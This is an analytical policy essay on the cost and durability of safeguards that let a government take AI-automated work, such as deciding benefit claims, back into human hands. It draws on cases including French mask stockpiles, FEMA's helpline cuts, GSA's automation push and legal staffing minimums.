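In January 2025 the British government published its own savings figure of £45 billion a year. According to Computer Weekly's *Will the government be able to achieve its £45bn savings target*, it reached the figure by scaling up an analysis of central government, the health service and the police to the whole public sector, and set no date for achieving it. Laura Gilbert, formerly the government's head of AI, called the method "perfectly good" but also "a guess". Parliament's Science, Innovation and Technology Committee criticised the figure as unsupported in *Rewiring the state* (2026). A month later, the National Audit Office was still discussing how to secure the savings,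 Dunton (2026) reported in *Cabinet Office and HM Treasury urged to 'up their game'*.

If the benefits office saved only half of what it expected, the reserve would cost about 11 per cent of the savings instead of 5. How the office saves matters at least as much. The institute's paper on the Department for Work and Pensions, also called *Governing in the Age of AI* (2024), estimates that AI could free up to 40 per cent of the time of all the department's staff, including those in job centres, worth close to £1 billion a year. If the benefits office let 40 per cent of its caseworkers go, it would save $20 million a year and keep 300. They could decide 60 per cent of claims by hand from the first morning, so the office wouldn't need a reserve. Cutting down to 50 caseworkers would save another $25 million a year, and the office should weigh the reserve's $2.4 million against that $25 million.

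Some governments may prefer not to cut posts. The British government says a digital assistant at the tax authority helped free about 400 staff for more complex work, according to WiredGov's *£16 billion productivity boost delivers better value and better services for taxpayers*. Those staff cost as much as before, but the authority could move them back if the assistant failed.

### When safeguards do harm

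Jennifer Pahlka, a former US deputy chief technology officer, argued against more controls in Senate testimony (Pahlka 2024, *Jennifer Pahlka on harnessing AI to improve government services and customer experience*). She worried that agencies would apply new AI rules to harmless tools, such as software that reads handwriting on envelopes. She also described how advice becomes compulsory. A 1996 law asked OMB for general guidance on making software systems work together. As the guidance passed down through the government, officials began to require a component that had been only an example. That component broke the software for new GPS satellites, but no one could get approval to remove it. The project ran years late and billions of dollars over budget.

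The same could happen with reversibility rules. The five cheapest safeguards cost $230,000 a year in the benefits office, and some of them, such as checking a random sample of files, cost nearly as much for a small system as for a large one. If an office saved two salaries by using AI to sort its post, the safeguards would cost more than the tool saved. A sensible official would then drop the tool, or avoid the rules by calling it something other than AI.

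Pahlka also objects that the work people do now is often poor. She told the Senate that one in six eligibility decisions in SNAP, the American food-aid programme, was substantively wrong, and that 44 per cent were wrong if procedural errors were counted. In Britain, according to the Tony Blair Institute, tribunals overturned more than half of the appealed refusals of personal independence payment, a disability benefit. People with weak cases may not appeal, so the share of all refusals that were wrong could be lower. The median wait for a decision was 15 weeks, longer than the 90-day stop in the example.

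If caseworkers got one claim in six wrong and the AI system got 8 per cent wrong, returning all one million claims to people would produce about 87,000 more wrong decisions a year. Ordinary errors would then give the office no reason to take the work back, and most of the option value would disappear. The insurance would still be useful, because if a court stopped the system, caseworkers could decide claims, though slowly and with some errors.

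A more accurate AI system also makes a long trial more expensive. If staff make errors in 5 per cent of claims and the system in 2 per cent, the half of the claims that staff handle over six months will contain about 7,500 more errors than if the system had handled them. At $1,500 each, those errors add about $11 million to the trial's $22.5 million in pay.

Pahlka objects more to paperwork than to keeping people. She wants Congress to fund steady teams that improve a system for years, because an agency that hires contractors for one project after another keeps losing knowledge. Her evidence also shows how hard it can be for people to take a function back. California's unemployment programme had nearly 10,000 pages of regulations, and a claims processor with 17 years at the agency still called himself "the new guy". Ten training days a year wouldn't prepare a reservist for that job. Simplifying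 the rules would make the programme cheaper to run and easier to take back, so it may be the best safeguard for a legislature to start with.

### Which functions need which safeguards

The full set of safeguards is worth buying for a function if an interruption would soon cause serious harm, the remaining staff couldn't handle the urgent work, and switching suppliers might not solve the problem. Few functions meet all three conditions.

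| Function | Harm from a month without AI | What to buy |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding claims for income or housing support | People go without food or lose their homes | The full set, with a reserve or standing unit |
| Choosing companies for safety inspections | Inspectors visit the wrong sites | Usable records, a data export and a yearly drill |
| Answering routine questions | Longer queues and some missed deadlines | A tested standby model and a data export |
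| Drafting letters, summarising documents, writing code | Staff work more slowly | A data export |
| Preparing monthly statistics | A late bulletin | A data export |

Inspections fall in the middle because the inspectors are still employed and can, for a while, choose sites using last year's list and their own knowledge. They would need to practise doing this and to know why the AI system had ranked a site as dangerous.

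The US Department of Health and Human Services' use of Claude shows that a drafting tool needs few safeguards. The department gave Claude to all its staff in December 2025 and disabled it two months later, telling them it would preserve their user history, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic faces fallout across federal agencies from DOD clash*. Losing the tool was probably a nuisance, but staff could still write their own documents.

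A tool can move up the table without anyone deciding that it should. If the benefits office buys software to draft refusal letters and caseworkers gradually stop reading the files behind them, the software is deciding claims, and a data export is no longer a sufficient safeguard. Once a year, managers could ask how many urgent claims the staff could decide the next morning without the tool. If that is fewer than would arrive, the office needs a reserve.

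## Whether the safeguards survive budget pressure

A benefits office that buys the full set of safeguards must fund them every year, and the people who argued for them will eventually move to other jobs. If the chance of a forced stop is 5 per cent a year, a minister who abolishes the reserve, which costs $2.38 million a year, at the start of a four-year term saves $9.5 million and has an 81 per cent chance of leaving office before anyone needs it. Claimants would protest at once if the minister closed a local office, but they would not notice at first that the reserve was gone.

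### Why standby capacity erodes

In *Redundancy, Rationality, and the Problem of Duplication and Overlap* (1969), the political scientist Martin Landau challenged the idea that duplication in government is always waste. He borrowed from engineering the point that a system with spares can be more reliable than any of its parts. If the AI system has to stop in one year out of 20 and the reserve fails one time in ten, the office loses both in only one year out of 200. This figure assumes that the two failures are unrelated, but a cyberattack that locked the case database would stop the reserve staff too. Jonathan Bendor developed the argument in *Parallel Systems* (1985), using formal models and the experience of American public-transport agencies. It is still hard to win in a budget meeting, because a reserve that has never been used can look unnecessary.

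Cuts also tend to come in small steps. Jens Rasmussen, a Danish safety researcher, described in *Risk Management in a Dynamic Society* (1997) how organisations drift towards accidents. Managers look for savings, staff look for easier ways to work, and each change seems reasonable on its own. Together the changes push the organisation towards the limit of safe operation, which it may discover only by crossing it.

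Suppose the benefits office trims its reserve by a tenth each year for five years, then halves the training, so that reservists work at 40 per cent of normal speed instead of 60:

| | Reservists on the list | Full-speed posts they fill | Share of claims people could decide | Yearly cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 238 | 100 | 30% | $2.4 million |
| After five yearly cuts | 141 | 59 | 22% | $1.4 million |
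| After halving the training | 141 | 39 | 18% | $1.1 million |

The largest yearly cut lowers the share of claims that people could decide by only 2 percentage points. After the last cut, about 30,000 urgent claims would go undecided during a 90-day stop, though the office could still tell the legislature that it had a reserve of 141 people.

Voters give politicians little reason to resist cuts to these safeguards. In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (2009), Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra compared American election results with federal disaster spending. They found that voters rewarded the president's party for spending on relief but not on preparedness, even though, by their estimate, a dollar of preparedness prevented about $15 of later damage. Their evidence is about storms and floods, but voters seem even less likely to reward a minister for keeping a list of reserve caseworkers,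 because they have never heard of the list.

### Masks in France and the United States

France built up a large stock of masks in the 2000s in case of a pandemic. The health ministry later gave the size of the stock in written answers published by the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of parliament. One of these answers, *Nombre de masques dits FFP2*, covers FFP2 masks, which protect the wearer better than surgical masks.

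| End of year | Surgical masks | FFP2 masks |
|---|---|---|
| 2009 | 813 million | 398 million |
| 2012 | 730 million | 484 million |
| 2016 | No figure given | 76 million |
| 2017 | 754 million | 0 |
| 2019 | 535 million, of which about 103 million were usable and in date | 0 |

Other official counts differ. An inquiry by the upper house, the Sénat, found that the stock of FFP2 masks fell from 700 million in 2011 to 700,000 in 2016. A former head of Santé publique France, the public health agency, told the Assemblée nationale that he had inherited only 700,000 in May 2016. All the counts show that the FFP2 stock was nearly gone before the pandemic.

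The government deliberately let its stock of FFP2 masks shrink. According to a later report by the Assemblée nationale, officials relied on a debatable reading of the rules to exclude health workers from the groups the state stock covered, which left employers such as hospitals to buy their own. The report describes the reductions as happening "à bas bruit" (quietly). The benefits office could lose its reserve in the same way if a ministry decided that another department should provide the fallback and never checked whether it did.

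The surgical masks are a better warning about the reserve, because their number hardly fell as they aged. In 2017 France had more of them than in 2012, but most were over ten years old. In 2018 the health agency declared 613 million unfit, leaving 99 million, 60 per cent of which were due to expire at the end of 2019, according to the medical newspaper Le Quotidien du Médecin. The agency's doctrine called for a billion masks. The director general of health, Jérôme Salomon, ordered 50 million, fewer than he needed to replace those about to expire. A list of reservists can become unreliable in the same way, because people can forget the rules while they are still on it.

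There were reasons besides money. The agency's former head told deputies that several people involved in the decisions did not really believe masks were useful for the general population, Le Quotidien du Médecin reported. French officials had also seen the government face years of criticism for waste after it ordered 94 million doses of swine-flu vaccine in 2009 but vaccinated only around 6 million people.

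In 2009 the US Strategic National Stockpile, the federal reserve of medical supplies, sent out about 85 million N95 respirators, the American equivalent of FFP2 masks, and the government never replaced most of them. The stockpile's yearly budget fell from about $596 million in 2010 to about $478 million in 2013, and its managers spent much of it on vaccines and drugs against threats such as anthrax and smallpox. This was defensible because hardly anyone else would buy those products. But in early March 2020 the stockpile had only about 12 million usable respirators, and the health department estimated that the country could need up to 3.5 billion in a severe pandemic.

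The benefits office could also use up its reserve. After a 90-day stop, many reservists would be tired, their employers would be impatient, and some reservists would resign. The office would have to recruit replacements just when the finance ministry wanted to recover the cost of the emergency.

### The flood helpline

A benefits office's spare capacity is its staff, so FEMA's helpline for disaster survivors is a closer comparison than masks. After two hurricanes in autumn 2024, calls returned to normal in early 2025, and FEMA told federal auditors that it "reduced its surge support resources by about 50 percent", according to E&E News. The change must have seemed sensible at the time, because it let the agency concentrate on the hundreds of thousands of people who had already registered for aid.

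Texas then flooded in July, and GAO's *Disaster Assistance High-Risk Series* (2026) reports that many survivors of the floods and of the earlier hurricanes could not reach anyone when they tried to apply by phone. Between 6 and 10 July, FEMA left as many as 84 per cent of calls unanswered, and average waits peaked at about an hour, according to the GAO passages quoted in Banner and Backbone's *The Government Cut People First. Here's What the Record Shows It Cost*.

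The same newsletter checked 12 federal lapses since January 2025 and found official records linking only two of them, the helpline and the tax authority's handling of paper returns, to lost capacity. The staff cuts of 2025 may have done less damage than critics expected. Or official reports may seldom establish why a service failed, in which case ministers can keep cutting without anyone blaming them for the result.

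### Agencies that cut staff before they automate

The benefits office automated its work and then let its caseworkers go. Several American agencies are cutting staff before they automate. Federal employment has fallen by a net 278,000 people under the Trump administration, including about 16,700 technology specialists, according to Federal News Network's *Trump administration builds on Tech Force model to recruit IT workers* (2026). An agency that has already lost its caseworkers can't run the old process alongside the new one for long. With fewer engineers, it will also struggle to test a standby model or rebuild a system from escrow.

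Some officials now argue that they no longer have enough people to supervise AI closely. Rudolf Rojas, an IT security lead at the Department of Agriculture, called keeping a human in the loop "untenable" because "we just don't have the resources anymore", according to FedScoop's *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts*. But he said agents should have minimal privileges and should run without a person only where the agency has a good risk framework, has analysed its networks and monitors them continuously.

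These conditions would limit the damage an agent could do, but the agency would still need people to take over its work if it had to shut the agent down. The monitoring also needs skilled staff. Kevin Walsh, a director at GAO, told the same conference that the government was "over its skis" and needed the expertise to recognise when an AI tool was wrong.

Ankur Saini, a technology chief at the Department of Transportation, made an argument that doesn't depend on budget cuts. For "transformative" uses, he saw no option but to take the human out of the loop, because otherwise "your human will always be your limiting factor", according to FedScoop's *DOT considers taking humans out of the AI loop*. One of the agencies he serves carries out about 500,000 inspections a year in an industry with around 7 million drivers, and it believes many fraudulent trucking companies escape inspection.

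Saini said agencies could hand over benign decisions without handing over everything, and he has a good case for the tasks he described, such as having an agent ask a trucking company for documents. If the agents stopped, the inspectors could write the requests themselves, though they would reach fewer companies. His argument would be much weaker for decisions that stop someone's income. Officials at the Department of Energy and the agency that runs Medicare said at the same event that they would never replace people, but a later budget could override those promises.

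The General Services Administration (GSA), which handles buildings and purchasing for the federal government, has the most detailed plan. Its *Federal EOA Playbook* (2026) sets a goal of shifting a million hours from low-value to high-value work over the 2026 and 2027 fiscal years. That is a year's work for about 670 people, at 1,500 hours each. According to *Ready or Not, AI Government is Already Here*, in the newsletter Savage Minds, the agency had cut nearly 40 per cent of its staff since October 2024.

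GSA's deputy head, Michael Lynch, said in April that the aim was to "not replace people" but to move them to more valuable work. He also said that having fewer staff had not slowed the agency down (Washington Technology, *GSA No. 2 talks 'million hours challenge,' scaling agency AI efforts*, 2026). By June he had reported 400,000 hours automated and another 500,000 saved by simplifying or dropping work (Nextgov, *GSA's AI adoption is driving significant time savings, officials say*, 2026). GSA notes that its earlier savings figures for dropped and simplified work are unaudited estimates made before each project began. Its playbook lists staff and contractor reductions among the targets an agency might set.

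The playbook's main example is GSA's own finance office, which shrank from 450 to 343 posts between 2018 and 2020, mostly because it didn't replace people who left during a hiring freeze. The office improved, certifying 95.9 per cent of funds on time, up from 87.7 per cent, and clearing all its serious audit findings. This is evidence that an agency can cut staff and improve, though GSA chose the example and doesn't say how much of the improvement came from automation.

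The finance office also dropped second-level reviews that were "redundant and did not identify discrepancies". It may have been right, since a check that never finds anything could well be a waste of time. But managers could use the same reasoning to abolish a drill the office always passes or a reserve it has never called on.

GSA's method has no step for returning an automated process to staff. However, GSA does tell agencies to map each process in detail before automating it, including who does each task and how long it takes. An agency that kept those maps up to date would have the start of a manual for returning the work to staff, at almost no extra cost.

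Other agencies are using AI to fill gaps their own cuts may have made. The health department's civil rights office listed two AI pilots in 2025 as answers to "staffing shortages", the same year the department fired thousands of employees (FedScoop's *HHS's reported AI uses soar, including pilots to address staff 'shortage'*). In The Regulatory Review's *Challenges of the Chainsaw Approach to Public Sector Automation*, the legal scholar Michael Karanicolas argues that agencies which automate key functions should plan how to retire their AI systems, partly because a court ruling against one AI-based enforcement action could taint years of others. He adds that mass layoffs make oversight harder, so an agency would do best to write that plan before the people who understand the work leave.

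### Minimum staffing in law

A legislature could protect the reserve by setting a minimum by law, as the United States does for nuclear control rooms. A plant with one operating reactor must have at least two senior operators and two other operators on each shift, all licensed by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. They must also pass an operating test every year to stay qualified, so a plant can't meet the minimum with people who have forgotten how to do the job.

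The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's minimum for reactor control room crews has held for decades, though the commission does adjust it. In 2021 its staff approved a crew of three to run up to 12 of NuScale's new small reactors, after the company argued that they needed much less attention. That is a reasonable way to change a minimum, because the company had to make its case to a regulator that doesn't profit from a smaller crew.

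A minimum staffing rule can fail, as happened with American nursing homes. In 2024 the Biden administration required the homes to provide 3.48 hours of nursing care per resident per day, and the industry objected that it could neither find nor afford the staff. A federal judge struck down the main requirements in April 2025, and in July Congress used a budget law to block enforcement until 2034. Government health programmes pay for much of nursing-home care, so Congress had its own reason to want lower costs.

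The benefits office is more like the nursing homes, because the legislature that would set its minimum also pays for it. One remedy is for the law that allows the AI system to decide claims to make the minimum a condition of that permission. Ministers who stopped paying for the reserve would then lose the authority to use the system. The minimum should also specify what the people in the reserve must be able to do, for instance decide 30 per cent of claims within ten working days of a stop. If it required only 238 names, the office could comply by listing untrained people.

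### Money set aside in advance

American nuclear plant owners must show that they can pay to dismantle their reactors, and most build up a trust fund while the plant is still earning money. The owner can't spend the fund on anything else, so managers can't draw on it to get through a bad year. The funds can still fall short. After the 2008 financial crisis, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission asked the owners of 18 plants to explain how they would make up the losses. In Britain, taxpayers put £5.1 billion into a similar fund in 2020–21, as estimates of the cost of dismantling the reactors kept rising.

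Coal companies in the United States must post a bond before they start digging, so that the state can restore the land if they fail to. But some states have let large companies "self-bond", backing the promise with little more than their own finances. When Peabody Energy filed for bankruptcy in 2016, it had more than $1 billion in self-bonds. It replaced them with outside guarantees as it left bankruptcy, but a company that had failed for good could not have done so. A benefits office that promised to pay for its reserve from future savings would also be backing a promise with little more than its own finances.

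The office could pay for its reserve up front, while it still has plenty of money. Funding the reserve for four years, the length of one authorisation, would cost $9.5 million, about a fifth of the $45 million the office saves in its first full year. If the office put the $9.5 million into a separate fund that could pay only for reservists, their training and their drills, less of the reserve's funding would be exposed to cuts in next year's budget.

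Legislatures sometimes take money from such funds. Many American states add a charge to phone bills to pay for emergency call centres, and the Federal Communications Commission reports each year on states that spend the money on other things. It found that states diverted about $200 million in 2018. An agency also can't use the fund to hire reservists during a hiring freeze like the one in GSA's finance office, so the law that sets up the fund would have to exempt them from freezes.

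### Outside inspectors

An independent inspector can make an unannounced loss public if they control the report. Santé publique France commissioned experts to advise on masks in 2018, and they suggested a stock of a billion. According to Le Quotidien du Médecin, emails that the French senators published show that "besoin" (need) replaced "stock" in the report because Salomon no longer wanted a dormant stock. An inspector of the benefits office's reserve should therefore send the findings straight to the legislature, without showing drafts to the officials who would have to pay.

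Reporting on a regular schedule also helps. GAO has recommended that FEMA report its workforce planning results to Congress before each hurricane season (Inside Climate News' *FEMA Downsizing Exacerbates Longstanding Problems, Imperils Disaster Response, Federal Watchdog Says*). A similar yearly report on the benefits office could give the number of reservists, how many passed their last refresher and how many claims they decided in the last drill. Legislators would then see the decline from 30 to 18 per cent while it was happening.

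Governments can also cut inspectors. In January 2025 President Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general, who audit federal departments from within. GAO answers to Congress, so he couldn't dismiss its staff, but later that year a House committee proposed cutting its budget by about half. The final budget left its funding unchanged. An inspector who answers to the legislature seems the safer choice, though legislators who want savings may also not want reports about the reserve.

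### Making a cut cost something at once

These protections would work better if a minister who cut the reserve faced the cost immediately. The rule for failed drills would ensure this, because it moves work from the AI system to staff when people fall short of the target. Without the reserve, the 50 remaining caseworkers could decide only 10 per cent of claims, against a target of 30 per cent. The office would then need 100 new caseworkers to decide another 20 per cent of claims, at a cost of $10 million a year, more than four times what it saved by cutting the reserve. A government could repeal the rule in the same bill that abolished the reserve, but it would have to do so in public.

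A legislature shouldn't make the reserve impossible to cut, because cutting it is sometimes right, for instance once a tested standby model can cover most forced stops. A finance ministry could also fairly object that every programme says it needs protection, and that a government that protects them all loses control of its budget. The law could let ministers end the reserve if they first published the consequence, in this case that about 49,300 urgent claims would be waiting after a 90-day stop.

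Giving reserve staff work that the law doesn't let the AI system do can also protect them from budget cuts. If they decide ordinary claims, the office can abolish their unit and have the AI system take over its share the next day. But if claimants have a right to have a person review a refusal, cutting the reviewers creates a queue within days.

The ratings below are judgements. They assume an office without a legal minimum, a separate fund or an outside inspector.

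| Safeguard | Yearly cost | How visible its loss would be | Likelihood of surviving a cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal power to stop the system | Almost none | High, because a law has to change | High |
| Exit clause | Almost none until the office leaves | Low until the next dispute with the supplier | High during the contract, lower at renewal |
| Daily data export | $50,000 | Medium, if someone checks the files | High |
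| Usable case records | $50,000 for the yearly check | Medium, because appeals get harder | High for the records, medium for the check |
| Escrow with a test rebuild | $50,000 | Low until the supplier fails | Medium, with the test likely to go first |
| Tested standby model | $38,000 per test | Low until a supplier withdraws its model | Medium |
| Outside copy of the log, inventory of accounts | Small | Low until something goes wrong | Medium |
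| Call-back list | Almost none | Low, because the names stay on file | High on paper, low in practice |
| Rotating staff | $1.3 million | Low, and their managers may be glad to have them back | Low |
| Paid reserve | $2.4 million | Low until a stop | Low |
| Standing unit | $10 million | High for its staff and their union, low for claimants | Low |
| Drills | $42,000 each | Low, unless a missed drill has to be reported | Low, because they can embarrass managers |
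| Six months of parallel running | $22.5 million, once | Low until errors appear | Low, as Canada's Phoenix pay system showed |
| Sunset provision | Small, mostly the cost of the review | High, because the date is in the law | High, though renewal may become routine |
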